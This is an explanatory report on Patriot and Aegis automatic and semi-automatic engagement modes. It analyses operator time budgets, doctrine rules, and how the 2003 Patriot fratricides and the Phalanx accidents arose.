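# Automatic engagement modes in Aegis and Patriot air defense and the 2003 Patriot fratricides

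## How an air-defense engagement works and how little time it allows

Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles from the ground. Aegis does the same job from US Navy cruisers and destroyers, and both can fire without a person approving each shot. In March and April 2003, during the US-led invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Both times the system had falsely reported an incoming missile.

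Patriot batteries succeeded in all nine of their attempts to intercept Iraqi missiles in the 2003 Iraq war, according to *Patriot*, a reference page by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, counts eleven engagements in total, two of them fratricides. So nearly one engagement in five was against a friendly aircraft. How such an error happens depends on what the equipment does, what it leaves to the crew, and how many seconds the crew has.

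### The equipment and the people

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station, up to eight launchers, and supporting generators and antennas. The radar does most of the sensing by itself. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, a manual chapter on the generation of equipment used in combat in 2003, describes the radar's tasks, including searching the sky, classifying and identifying targets, and guiding the battery's missiles. The launchers stand some distance away and receive commands by fiber-optic cable or radio.

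The only part of the battery where people sit is the engagement control station, a truck-mounted shelter with two consoles. According to CSIS, a tactical control officer approves targets and checks them against the rules of engagement (the orders that define when a unit may fire), an assistant carries out the launch, and a third soldier handles communications. Several batteries answer to a battalion, whose shelter holds a tactical director, an assistant, and a panel that displays the status of every battery. In Hawley's diagram of the system, an Air Force controlling authority above the battalion holds engagement authority, the right to order or permit a shot.

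Aegis has the equivalent parts on one ship. *The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025), an article from the Navy center that engineers the system, describes a SPY radar that detects and follows targets, a computing system called Command and Decision that merges data from several sensors into one file of tracks, a Weapon Control System that calculates when and where to intercept, and a fire control radar that guides the missiles. The crew works in the combat information center, which holds the displays and weapon consoles.

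### What the defense has to stop

Aircraft usually give the most warning, but it is difficult to tell whose they are because, according to the U.S. Army's December 2020 air and missile defense manual, friendly and enemy countries may fly the same type.

A cruise missile is in effect a small pilotless aircraft with a warhead. It can fly lower than 50 meters, and the Army rates it the hardest air target to detect and intercept. An anti-radiation missile homes in on radar emissions, which makes the battery the target, and the aircraft that launches it usually stays outside the defense's reach. A tactical ballistic missile is a short-range rocket that burns out early and then falls on its target along a ballistic path. It reflects little radar energy and arrives fast, with little warning.

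### From detection to abort

An engagement starts with a search, in which the radar sends out pulses and the computer picks out the returns that might come from an object of interest. The crew decides where the radar points and how it is configured, but does not detect objects by eye.

Next, the computer links successive detections into a track, a running record of one object's position, speed and course. Every later step uses this track. The operator at the console sees only a symbol and some numbers, not the object itself. A false track, one with no real object behind it, can produce the same symbol and the same kind of numbers.

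The software classifies a track as an aircraft, a cruise missile or a ballistic missile by comparing its behavior with what is expected of each type. An operator who doubts the result has only the same radar data to check it against, unless another sensor or a headquarters can provide more information.

Identification determines whose object it is. The U.S. Army also counts nationality as part of classification, which blurs a distinction that is important in the 2003 cases. The main electronic tool is IFF (identification friend or foe). The defender transmits a coded radio question, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft automatically answers with the right code. A correct answer is good evidence of a friend. The lack of a valid reply is much weaker evidence of an enemy, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder or the wrong code also fails to give one. Even so, the Army lists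 failure to give the proper code among the grounds on which a commander may declare an aircraft hostile. Crews also check whether a track fits the routes, altitudes and times agreed for friendly aircraft.

Operators skip most of this process for ballistic missiles. Their flight path is so distinctive that the Army bases the rules for engaging them on trajectory and generally treats them as hostile, so classifying a track as a ballistic missile usually also identifies it as hostile. Missiles carry no transponder, so operators expect no reply to an IFF query. If the software labels a friendly aircraft as a missile and the aircraft's transponder is dead, the lack of a reply is consistent with the label.

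The computer then predicts where the threat will land and pairs it with a launcher. Next, the shot needs authorization, often from a level of command above the battery, though the Army wants that authority delegated as far down as possible. Every commander keeps the right of self-defense, so a battery might fire at a track that looks like a missile heading toward it without referring the decision to higher command.

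After the launch command, the radar picks up the interceptor, and a two-way data link opens between the interceptor and the control station. The computer steers it close to the target, and its own seeker helps guide it the rest of the way. Hawley notes that an operator can still abort the interceptor during flight. Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, a Naval Postgraduate School project, list the PAC-3, Patriot's newer interceptor, at about 83 km per minute with a reach of 20 km. At that speed, the whole flight lasts about 14 seconds, so an operator must recognize a mistake and abort within that time.

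### Approving a shot and stopping one

Patriot crews can run their system in a semi-automatic or an automatic mode, and Aegis crews get a similar choice from doctrine statements, which are if-then rules that they set in advance. In semi-automatic mode, an interceptor launches only if a person approves the shot, but in automatic mode it launches unless someone stops it. Hawley uses the common labels "in the loop" for the person who must approve the shot and "on the loop" for the person who can only stop it, a role also known as supervisory control.

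If a launch needs the operator's approval, an operator with doubts can wait for another radar update or ask the battalion. But an operator who can only veto must order a stop before the software finishes its sequence, knowing that a wrong veto may let a real missile through. CSIS describes Patriot engagements as nearly autonomous, with only the final launch decision left to a person. That is accurate for the semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system can also launch without human approval.

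In *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air defense systems, Bode and Watts (2021) argue that operators have shifted from actively controlling these systems to passively supervising them, and that the systems' speed is one reason the remaining human control has little substance. Hawley makes a narrower claim. Ballistic missile engagements are too fast and complicated for people to run directly, but Hawley's early work on Patriot supported the view that automatic mode did not suit ordinary air threats. The time available varies enormously with the kind of target, which mostly supports Hawley's claim.

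### The time budget

A radar cannot detect what lies below its horizon. For a radar at height h₁ and a target at height h₂, both in meters, the greatest distance in kilometers at which one has a line of sight to the other is about

d ≈ 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

Each term is the distance to the horizon from that height, √(2Rh). The constant comes from setting R to four thirds of the Earth's real radius, a standard correction because the lower atmosphere bends radio waves downward.

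A ship's radar 16 m above the water can first detect a cruise missile flying at 4 m when the missile comes over the horizon, about 25 km away. At 300 m/s, a little under the speed of sound, the missile reaches the ship in 82 seconds. At 800 m/s it takes 31 seconds. Raising the radar to 25 m adds only 4 km, or 14 seconds against the slower missile. But an aircraft at 10,000 m comes over the horizon more than 400 km away, so the radar's own range sets the limit. Jones and colleagues list that range as 310 km for the Aegis SPY-1, and an aircraft at 250 m/s takes about twenty minutes to cover it.

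The crew gets only part of the 82 or 31 seconds. Suppose the crew wants to destroy the missile at least 5 km from the ship, with an interceptor that averages 1,200 m/s, the speed Jones and colleagues give for the Navy's Standard Missile 2. Suppose the equipment also needs ten seconds: four to build a firm track, three to classify it and run the IFF query, and three to compute the shot and launch the interceptor. The 5 km and the ten seconds are round numbers for illustration.

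| Seconds | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 800 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From horizon to impact | 82 | 31 |
| From horizon to 5 km from the ship | 66 | 25 |
| From horizon to the last useful launch | 62 | 20 |
| Left for people, after ten seconds of machine work | 52 | 10 |
| Left for people, if the ship keeps time for a second shot | 40 | none |

The last row is based on shoot-look-shoot, the U.S. Army's term for firing one interceptor, checking the result, and firing another if the first missed. If the check and second launch take five seconds, the first interceptor fired at the faster missile would have to leave about five seconds after detection, before the equipment had finished its work. The alternative is a salvo of two interceptors launched at nearly the same moment, which the Army prescribes when there is no time to check the result of a first shot.

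In ten seconds, an operator has to notice the alert, read the track, compare it with known friendly traffic and give the order. One radio exchange with a higher headquarters could use up most of that time. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, deputy commander of US Central Command during the fighting with Yemen's Houthi forces in the Red Sea, gave a similar figure for a different weapon. In an interview quoted in TWZ's *Navy Has Fired Around 100 Standard Series Missiles At Houthi Drones, Missiles*, he said that a destroyer captain has "about nine to 15 seconds" to decide whether to shoot down an anti-ship ballistic missile traveling at about Mach 5. According to the Palestine Chronicle's report on the same interview, Cooper put the time from launch to impact at about 75 seconds, so the captain has roughly an eighth to a fifth of the flight to decide.

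Jones and colleagues divided the sequence more finely, into 17 steps. Their hardest case is a hypersonic missile that a SPY-1 radar detects 310 km away, 1.51 minutes from impact. That leaves about five seconds per step if the time is divided evenly, and if one step takes longer, the others must speed up or the defense fails. The same division gives 1.8 seconds per step against the 800 m/s cruise missile. They also tried setting the degree of automation by risk. A person picked from the computer's suggestions in steps where a machine's error would do the most damage, such as checking how close friendly forces are and choosing the attack. This arrangement was too slow against a missile that allowed 9.7 minutes, so the team had to automate more than it would have based on its risk ratings alone.

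The result is revealing but tentative, because the team derived the step times from the threat's flight time and an assumed curve for the time automation saves, without timing any crews. The team also assumed that every detection and every shot would succeed, which makes the defense look more effective than it would be.

Misclassifying an aircraft as a missile also reduces the time a crew has to respond. A crew tracking an aircraft may have minutes to work out whose it is. If the software labels the same aircraft a missile, the crew has seconds to respond and must notice the wrong label in that time.

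### Several missiles at once

All of these figures, including the simulation's, are for a single missile. The U.S. Army expects enemies to fire more missiles than a defense can engage, and to mix ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and drones so that they arrive at nearly the same time from different directions and heights.

Radars and computers can follow many tracks at once, up to a limit, but a person makes decisions more or less one at a time. If each decision takes nine seconds, the low end of Cooper's range, and several 300 m/s missiles cross the horizon together, the 52 seconds in the table allow five decisions. With 800 m/s missiles, there is time for only one.

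A crew can fall behind even when missiles arrive one at a time. If missiles arrive every s seconds and each decision takes t seconds, with t larger than s, the delay grows by t − s with every arrival, and the nth missile waits (n − 1)(t − s) seconds before anyone considers it. With nine-second decisions and a missile every five seconds, the crew falls four seconds further behind each time. It is first late for the twelfth arrival against the slower missile and for the second against the faster one.

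More people can share the work. For example, the Army allows separate weapons control positions, one for ballistic missiles and one for aircraft. Two positions can handle roughly twice as many tracks, but the operator at each still has no more than ten seconds for a fast track.

The pressure a raid puts on a crew depends more on its timing than its size. According to a Task & Purpose article on the destroyer USS Carney, the Houthis fired twelve attack drones and two land-attack cruise missiles over ten hours, an average of about one every forty minutes. CENTCOM (2024) reported that two other destroyers, USS Stockdale and USS O'Kane, defeated three anti-ship ballistic missiles, three drones and an anti-ship cruise missile in the Gulf of Aden on November 30 and December 1, 2024, but did not give the intervals between them. A crew could deal with seven weapons separately if they were spread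 over a night, but would be overrun if all seven arrived within a minute and it had to approve each shot by hand.

A raid can include more missiles than the crew has time to review. If every shot needs approval, the excess missiles arrive with nothing fired at them. If the crew can only veto, the system fires at all of the missiles and at any false tracks among them, and the number of launches that nobody has reviewed rises with the size of the raid.

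## Setting the engagement mode on a Patriot battery

A Patriot crew selects semi-automatic or automatic mode at its consoles, following the unit's standing procedures. *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a U.S. Army field manual cleared for public release in 1994, describes both modes step by step. It is a good guide to how the modes work, but it predates the upgrades that let Patriot engage ballistic missiles and is not evidence of the settings that batteries used in 2003.

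### The queue on the screen

In both modes, the software keeps a list of targets to engage, most urgent first, which the Army calls the to-be-engaged queue. Whether the software may fire at a target by itself depends on how the target is identified and on the weapons control status, which higher command sets to one of three levels. Under "weapons free" the software may engage both hostile and unknown targets. Under "weapons tight" it may engage only hostile ones. Under "weapons hold" it may not engage any target, although an operator can still fire at a hostile one by hand. At all three levels, the software may not engage targets identified as friendly.

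The software re-ranks the queue every second. It sorts targets first by the importance of the site they threaten, then mostly by how quickly an interceptor could reach them. When the order changes, a target number blinks on the operator's screen, but the operator must press a button to see the new order.

Two countdowns appear beside each target. One gives the seconds left before a launch would be too late to protect the site. The other is the release time. In semi-automatic mode, a release time of zero means the operator can now fire with a good chance of a hit. In automatic mode, it means the battery is about to fire on its own.

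### Semi-automatic mode

The operator selects a target, normally the one at the top of the queue, and presses the engage button. The software then picks a launcher, reserves radar time to guide the interceptor, sends a last IFF query and launches. Even in this mode, the operator mainly decides whether to shoot at the target, and the software handles nearly everything else.

If the operator does nothing, the battery does not fire, and if the target is a real missile, it gets through. When the last-launch countdown passes zero, the target drops to the bottom of its priority group. The software removes it from the queue once interception is no longer possible.

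### Automatic mode

In automatic mode, the software works through the same queue but starts the engagements itself. If it cannot engage the top target immediately, it may move on to the next. The operators can still order an engagement manually, but their main job is to monitor the system.

If they do nothing, the battery fires once two conditions hold. The target must be close enough for a good chance of a hit, and it must have spent a minimum time on the queue. The U.S. Army calls this minimum the operator override time, and the 1987 software accepted any value from 0 to 30 seconds. Leaving aside delays while the radar is busy guiding other interceptors, the launch comes

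t = max(a, r)

seconds after the target joins the queue, where a is the time until the target comes within effective range and r is the override time. An aircraft that joins the queue 40 seconds outside effective range gives the crew 40 seconds to object. One that pops up from behind a hill, already in range, gives the crew only r seconds. With r set to zero, the crew gets no time at all.

A long override time can delay a launch until it is too late. In the earlier time budget, the 800 m/s cruise missile left ten seconds for people, so an override time of more than ten seconds would be too long. The Army requires the software both to respect the override time and to fire soon enough to protect the site, but does not say which requirement takes priority when they conflict.

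*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level 6, it gives the operator a limited time to veto, and at level 7, it acts and then informs the operator. On this scale, Patriot's semi-automatic mode is at about level 5. Automatic mode is at level 6 if the override time, a number in a settings table, is long enough to use. For a target already in range, an override time of zero moves automatic mode to level 7.

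### Where a shot can still be stopped

In automatic mode, an operator can change a target's identity to friendly or put a hold on the target before launch. Setting the weapons control status to hold stops automatic fire at every target.

The software checks for such changes again just before launch and sends a last IFF query, which can also stop the shot. A valid reply in Mode 4, the encrypted military mode, cancels the engagement and marks the target as a friend. A valid reply in one of the unencrypted modes puts the engagement on hold. If the battery's IFF equipment isn't working, the software skips the query and proceeds with the launch.

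After launch, an operator can abort a single interceptor or shut off the radar. Shutting off the radar destroys every interceptor in the air, so doing it to stop one suspected bad shot during a raid would destroy the good ones too. It also erases the battery's tracks, leaving the battery blind until it starts searching again.

The choice of mode also affects how much damage a mistake can do. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) measures a system's potential for damage by what it can do between the start of a failure and a person correcting it. In semi-automatic mode, the battery needs a new approval for each target, so it doesn't fire at a false track unless someone approves it. In automatic mode, the battery can keep firing at false tracks until someone intervenes or the missiles run out. A full battery of the 1987 type had 32 missiles, four on each of eight launchers.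 A cutoff setting let the crew reserve missiles for the most serious threats, but a false track that seemed to be heading for an important site would count as one.

### Launcher status

A battery's launchers can be on standby or at ready, and a launcher on standby cannot fire. Hawley reports that after the Tornado shootdown in 2003, batteries put their launchers on standby so they could stay in automatic mode without firing. Commanders apparently wanted a second look at a target before firing.

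Mode and launcher status combine in four ways:

| | Launchers on standby | Launchers at ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic mode | No launch. The crew must bring a launcher to ready and also approve the shot. | The battery launches only if the operator approves the shot. |
| Automatic mode | No launch. Bringing a launcher to ready removes the only block. | The battery launches at any eligible target unless someone stops it. |

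An order to bring the launchers to ready is dangerous because its effect depends on the battery's mode. In semi-automatic mode, the crew only prepares to fire, because somebody still has to approve a shot. In automatic mode, the same order lets the first available launcher fire at any target that qualifies. The order doesn't name a target, and nobody has to check one before carrying it out. A battalion's tactical director gave this order before the F/A-18 shootdown, intending only to get ready.

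The director sat in the battalion's shelter, but what the order would do depended on the mode set at the batteries. According to Hawley, the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure.

The override time might also run out while the launchers are on standby. In the 1987 software, it was the minimum time a target stayed on the queue, and a target was not removed for lack of a usable launcher. If the 2003 software worked the same way, the battery could fire at a target that had already waited that long as soon as a launcher came to ready, leaving the operator no time to review the engagement.

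Standby reliably prevented a launch, but only while it was in effect. Lifting it did not return the decision to launch to a person, whereas switching to semi-automatic mode would have.

### The Safeguard origin

Hawley once asked a systems engineer at Patriot's prime contractor where the logic of the automatic mode came from. The engineer said it was adapted from the engagement logic in Safeguard, the first operational US defense against ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. This is one engineer's answer, retold decades later, but it would explain why automatic mode was a much bigger jump in automation than semi-automatic mode, which was only slightly more automated than Hawk, the missile system before Patriot.

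In Safeguard, people gave permission to start and the computer then controlled most of the battle. Hawley considers this reasonable for a system meant to defend against a nuclear attack at the edge of space, where there was little friendly traffic to hit by mistake. In a nuclear war, commanders would also have accepted almost any risk of error to stop a warhead. Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft and ambiguous radar returns, where misclassification and misidentification are more likely. Hawley says Patriot included the automatic mode because it was available and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies.

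Before Patriot entered service in January 1984, some in the Army wanted automatic to be the preferred mode. Hawley's early studies were evidence against this because they found the logic "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. Hawley recalls that the guidance at fielding was not to use automatic mode.

In a February 1987 manual, the U.S. Army called automatic the preferred engagement mode because it expected future conflicts to be intense. This is compatible with the earlier account if the Army changed its guidance between 1984 and 1987, or if different offices gave different advice. Either way, ballistic missiles may not fully explain why automatic mode came into favor. The Army preferred it on paper a year before the first anti-missile upgrade, and for use against large numbers of aircraft, for which Hawley's studies had found it unsuitable.

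### The change after 1991

The Army began upgrading Patriot in 1988 to give it a limited ability to engage short-range ballistic missiles. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used that ability in automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. Hawley and colleagues describe the missile engagements of both Gulf wars as fully automatic, with operators monitoring.

Sources disagree about how well this worked in 1991. Hawley and colleagues wrote in 2005 that Patriot's success against the Scuds had dramatically shown the value of automation. But the physicist Theodore Postol had told a House committee in April 1992 that optical evidence indicated high miss rates, and Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) refers only to a "seeming success". By Hawley's account, the Army nonetheless came home confident in the automatic mode and kept relying on it, and his 1992 warnings to system and training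 developers changed nothing.

Even a perfect record against Scuds would have been weak support for that confidence, because shooting down real missiles gives little information about how often the mode would fire at a friendly aircraft or at nothing. The only evidence on this from the 1991 war is anecdotal. Hawley mentions reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, which people attributed to classification and identification errors in automatic mode.

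Hawley has described the shift to automatic control in two ways. In the 2017 account, the turning point came when crews switched to automatic and engaged the first Scud. In the 2007 report, control passed from people to the machine "by degrees" over 25 years, as developers added automation to deal with new threats. Both can be true, since the mode switch had been there from the beginning while the work around it changed slowly. The gradual version better explains why the operators' role changed so much without a matching change in procedures or training.

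### The all-or-none criticism

Hawley's main complaint about the design is that automatic mode was "mostly an all-or-none operating mode", with few "decision leverage points", or places where an operator could influence the engagement logic while it was running. Hawley and colleagues make a related point using Sheridan's distinction between sharing and trading control. People and computers share control when they handle different parts of a task at the same time, and trade it when one takes over from the other, as happens when a Patriot operator switches to automatic for a missile engagement.

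The criticism is consistent with the 1987 manual, although the manual lists many settings that a crew could adjust. Crews could rank the sites to defend, draw zones with different weapons control statuses, set the override time and reserve missiles. The battalion also had a function between the two modes that let an operator pick a target and leave the timing of the shot to the software. But most of these settings applied to whole areas or classes of targets, and crews chose many of them before the fighting started. Once the software had decided to engage a particular track, the operator could mostly just stop the engagement.

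Automatic mode had no setting to delay a shot when terrain would hide the target. The software predicted whether a hill would hide a target before the interceptor arrived, and it marked such targets with an M on the display. The U.S. Army advised operators to use their judgment and delay these shots if the target was not urgent. In automatic mode, the software made the same prediction but fired anyway, so an operator who agreed with the Army's advice had to intervene target by target.

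The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, came to a similar view after the 2003 shootdowns. Its full report on Patriot is classified, but in an extract that Hawley quotes, the board recommended moving away from a fully automated philosophy toward one that gave operators awareness and control of the engagement process.

### The case for automatic fire at missiles

Ballistic missile engagements are so fast and complex that Hawley does not want to abolish automatic mode, and Hawley and colleagues see no alternative to heavy automation in modern air defense. Hawley also warns that operators may trust the system too little and hold it back during a mass attack they cannot handle themselves.

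Lack of time is a stronger argument for automatic mode than complexity. In semi-automatic mode, at least as it worked in 1987, the computer already did the complicated work, including calculating the intercept, choosing the launcher and guiding the interceptor. Automatic mode also removed the operator's approval, which complexity alone does not justify. Lack of time can justify it if an incoming missile will land before the operator has judged the track, or if several missiles arrive together.

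This leaves room for designs between the two modes, and Patriot may have had one by 2003. Hawley describes the batteries in the F/A-18 case as being in "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode", which suggests that crews could automate fire at missiles while still approving each shot at an aircraft. That division matches Hawley's view of where automation is needed. It also means that a person has to approve a shot only when the track is classified as an aircraft, so the system can fire at a false missile track without approval.

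## Setting the firing rules on an Aegis ship

An Aegis crew writes many of the rules its ship fires by, in the form of if-then doctrine statements, whereas Patriot crews choose between modes that engineers designed. *Fire Control Systems*, a US Navy training text, describes operators using these statements to manage the SPY radar, the Command and Decision computer and the Weapons Control System. Some statements only direct the radar to concentrate on certain sectors, while others lead to a launch.

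*Trust in the Machine*, a Naval War College paper by a Navy commander (Montgomery, 2019), lists the conditions that a statement can use: the track's position, its course and speed, how close it will pass, its identity, its IFF response, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or underwater. The conditions do not include what the object really is, so the crew has to describe a missile by conditions that a missile will meet and that, they hope, a friendly aircraft will not.

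### One rule and three tracks

A crew that expects low-flying cruise missiles might write a statement under which the system fires at any air track that is within 30 km, below 500 m, faster than 200 m/s and due to pass within 2 km of the ship, unless the track has given a valid IFF reply or somebody has identified it as friendly. These numbers are invented for illustration.

Three tracks then approach. One is a missile, and the other two are friendly jets flying the same low path back to a nearby carrier.

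| Condition | Missile | Jet with working IFF | Jet with broken IFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 30 km | Yes, 25 km | Yes, 25 km | Yes, 25 km |
| Below 500 m | Yes, 4 m | Yes, 300 m | Yes, 300 m |
| Faster than 200 m/s | Yes, 300 m/s | Yes, 240 m/s | Yes, 240 m/s |
| Will pass within 2 km | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No valid IFF reply | Yes | No | Yes |
| Not identified as friendly | Yes | No | Yes, unless someone steps in |
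| Result | Ship fires | Ship holds fire | Ship fires |

The software applies the crew's rules correctly to all three tracks. It fires at the third because the crew's description of a missile also fits a friendly jet with a failed transponder. Transponder failures are common enough that *Autonomous Agent-Based Simulation of an AEGIS Cruiser Combat Information Center* (Calfee, 2003) includes simulated airliners that can lose their IFF signal in flight.

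The crew can still save the jet by marking it as friendly, and the 30 km limit gives them time to do so. A radar 16 m above the water can see a jet flying at 300 m from about 88 km away, roughly four minutes before the jet reaches 30 km and the rule applies. The missile only comes over the horizon at 25 km, so the rule applies to it as soon as the radar can see it.

Tightening the rule could also keep the ship from firing at a missile in time. Raising the minimum speed to 270 m/s would spare both jets, but also any missile slower than that. Firing only at tracks marked hostile would protect the jet too, but someone would first have to mark the missile hostile. In Calfee's simulation, every aircraft starts as unknown, and a decision-maker takes up to 15 seconds to classify it if aggressive and up to 30 if cautious. Calfee based those limits on interviews with air-defense experts rather than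 measured data. In the earlier time budget, people had ten seconds to deal with the 800 m/s missile, which is less than either limit.

Statements can also interact. Suppose the crew limits the firing rule to hostile tracks, but another statement automatically marks every fast, low, approaching track without IFF as hostile. The ship still fires at the jet, and a crew that checked only the firing rule would think it had fixed the problem. With 20 statements, there are 190 pairs to check, plus larger combinations.

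### From manual to Auto-Special

Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) gives the fullest public account of the firing modes, drawing on a visit to the Navy's Aegis training center in Dahlgren, Virginia. In the manual setting, people carry out each engagement themselves. Under Semi-Auto doctrine, the computer works out part of the firing solution (how to hit the target), and an operator decides whether to fire. Auto SM automates more of the sequence, but someone must still act before the ship fires. Under Auto-Special, the ship fires at any track that meets the conditions unless someone stops it.

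Auto SM (presumably for Standard Missile) keeps a person in the loop, as Patriot's semi-automatic mode does, though its name sounds more like Patriot's automatic mode. Scharre does not specify which steps Auto SM automates beyond those in Semi-Auto, so the boundary between the two Aegis modes is unclear.

A ship can also use several modes at once, such as Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles. If the crew in the example had written its rule under Auto SM, the ship would have prepared a shot at the jet and waited.

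At Dahlgren, Scharre timed sailors in a simulator as they fired once in each mode. The manual shot took well under a minute, and Semi-Auto took less than half as long. In Auto-Special, the missiles launched within a few seconds of the crew enabling firing. A manual shot would be fast enough against the 300 m/s missile in the earlier time budget, but the 800 m/s missile left the crew only 20 seconds to launch, which might be too short even for Semi-Auto. The sailors also faced one simulated target at a time and knew it was coming, so a crew in combat might take longer.

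Accounts differ on how much the Navy uses the automatic end of this range. *Fire Control Systems* describes Aegis as capable of a "fully automatic reaction" in intense air warfare, and the Los Angeles Times' *Shielding U.S. Warships*, from February 1991, says computers can control the weapons "if desired". Montgomery agrees that Aegis can fire automatically but writes that the Navy deliberately puts a person between detection and firing. Yet the sailors at Dahlgren practiced Auto-Special, which their commander, Captain Pete Galluch, said was for a "kill or be killed" situation. The accounts are consistent if Montgomery is describing routine operations and Galluch an emergency.

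### Writing the rules and stopping a shot

Months before a deployment, a board of the ship's officers and senior enlisted sailors starts drafting doctrine statements for the threats it expects. The captain approves the statements, and only the captain may activate them unless he or she delegates that authority in writing to the tactical action officer, who runs the combat information center on each watch. Montgomery says crews should update the statements whenever the ship moves to a region with different threats.

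Crews prepare separate sets of doctrine statements for normal conditions and for saturation, when more threats arrive than people can handle. Galluch told Scharre that he would group the saturation statements so that a single button would activate them all. He thought a crew could manage one or two missiles by hand, but that a watch of ten or twelve people who were also fighting small boats and controlling aircraft could miss something. Because activation takes seconds, he was comfortable sailing for months with no doctrine active.

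The main safeguard is the key-operated Fire Inhibit Switch. When the key is removed or turned to red, no voltage can reach the launch circuit, even if the software sends a launch command. Turning the key to green allows the weapons to fire. Montgomery writes that the switch controls the vertical missile launchers, while Scharre writes that it covers all of the ship's weapons.

When a crew arrives in its operating area, it activates its doctrine with the key at red and checks whether any local traffic would trigger a launch. This is a good test for common problems, but it would expose the flaw in the invented rule only if a low-flying jet with a broken transponder happened to pass by.

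The crew at Dahlgren also kept the key at red under Auto-Special, turned it to green only when a target appeared, and turned it back after the launch. Scharre concluded that they respected the automation without trusting it. But Auto-Special with the key at red is equivalent to a Patriot battery in automatic mode with its launchers on standby, because turning the key removes the last block on firing without approving a particular target. Aegis has the advantage that the people who activate the doctrine and turn the key work together in one room, so they are more likely to know what the key will do, but the switch itself would not prevent a mistake like the one before the F/A-18 shootdown.

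After a launch, the crew can still destroy its own missile in flight. The sailors at Dahlgren did this in the simulator by pressing a button, and the missile disappeared from the display a few seconds later.

### Phalanx and its accidents

Phalanx is a six-barreled, radar-guided 20 mm gun that shoots down missiles that get past a ship's other defenses. According to Naval Gazing, a naval history site, the US Navy ordered it as a last-ditch weapon when the Navy's early short-range missiles were still crude. The Los Angeles Times reported that Phalanx defends the ship at a range of one mile. A missile flying at 300 m/s covers that mile in about five seconds, and one flying at 800 m/s covers it in about two.

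In manual mode, the Phalanx gun's computer identifies a threat and recommends firing, and an operator fires. In automatic mode, the gun searches, selects a target, fires and checks whether it has destroyed the target, without an order. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) groups Phalanx with Aegis and Patriot as weapons that can select and engage targets under defined conditions. All three fit that description, but an Aegis crew can set a different rule for its missiles for each kind of threat, while the basic choice on Phalanx is whether the gun may fire by itself. The captain of the frigate USS Stark, which Iraqi missiles hit in 1987, said he had kept the gun in manual mode to protect friendly aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile*.

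On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Silkworm missile flew toward a group of allied ships. The battleship USS Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material meant to lure the missile away. The Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett was in automatic target-acquisition mode, and it locked onto the chaff and fired a burst. Four rounds hit Missouri, two to three miles away, without injuring anyone.

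On this account, the automatic mode was at fault because the gun selected a decoy as its target without an order from anyone. The crew contributed by leaving the gun in that mode with a friendly ship within range. Phalanx fires about 50 rounds a second, so an operator had little chance to stop the burst and could not abort rounds already in flight. The evidence is thin because the account comes from *the c ram in action*, a thread on an aviation forum, rather than from an official investigation.

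The cause of the second accident is better documented. On June 4, 1996, a US Navy A-6E Intruder was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yugiri during an exercise west of Hawaii when the destroyer's Phalanx hit the aircraft instead. Both aviators ejected, and the ship rescued them. The two navies stopped live firing. A Japanese navy official first suggested a mechanical problem, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996).

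Japan's Defense Agency blamed the crew that October. According to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996), the agency found that the gunnery officer gave the order to fire before anyone had contacted the plane to confirm its position, and that the captain did not notice the mistake.

Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173*, an unofficial database entry, puts the Intruder's speed at 340 knots and the target 5.5 to 6 km behind it. At that speed, the target would reach the same point a little over half a minute after the aircraft. If the order to fire came half a minute early, the aircraft would be where the target should have been. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* reports that the target was made to reflect radar so that the gun could lock on easily, but that the crew had the Intruder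 in their sights instead. The fault lay with the officer who released the gun without checking its target, and the published findings do not blame the gun's mode.

Requiring approval for each target would have addressed the Jarrett accident more directly than the Yugiri one, where a person ordered the shot. The US military's C-RAM, a land-based defense against rockets and mortars that uses a version of the same gun, has a safeguard for each kind of error. As Scharre described it in 2016, its software draws no-fire sectors around friendly aircraft, and an operator has to confirm that each target is a rocket or mortar round.

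### Comparing the Aegis and Patriot communities

*Army of None* presents Aegis as the better model for managing automation. Scharre argues that an Aegis captain uses automation to carry out decisions the captain has already made, whereas Patriot operators in 2003 relied on rules that designers had written years before. The decision-makers also differed in experience. Galluch had served for 18 years, including on three Aegis ships, before taking command of the destroyer USS Ramage. The officer who decided to fire in the first Patriot fratricide was a 22-year-old second lieutenant just out of training.

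Scharre bases his account of Aegis mostly on the Dahlgren visit, including Galluch's explanations and the simulated shots. His account of Patriot draws on the Army's findings after the shootdowns and on interviews with Hawley, who led the Army's three-year review. Hawley said that Aegis crews use their system daily at sea and get regular feedback on their performance, while Patriot crews train in what he called a "sham environment". The Army also judged Patriot commanders by how many trained crews they kept ready, so a commander who made training harder risked falling short.

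Hawley is a strong source on Patriot but an outsider on Aegis. The evidence also favors Aegis, because the head of a Navy training center arranged the Aegis demonstration, while the Patriot evidence comes from a review of that system's worst failures. Scharre also somewhat overstates the technical contrast between the two systems. He says Patriot crews had only a handful of operating modes, but the 1987 manual also describes many settings they could adjust.

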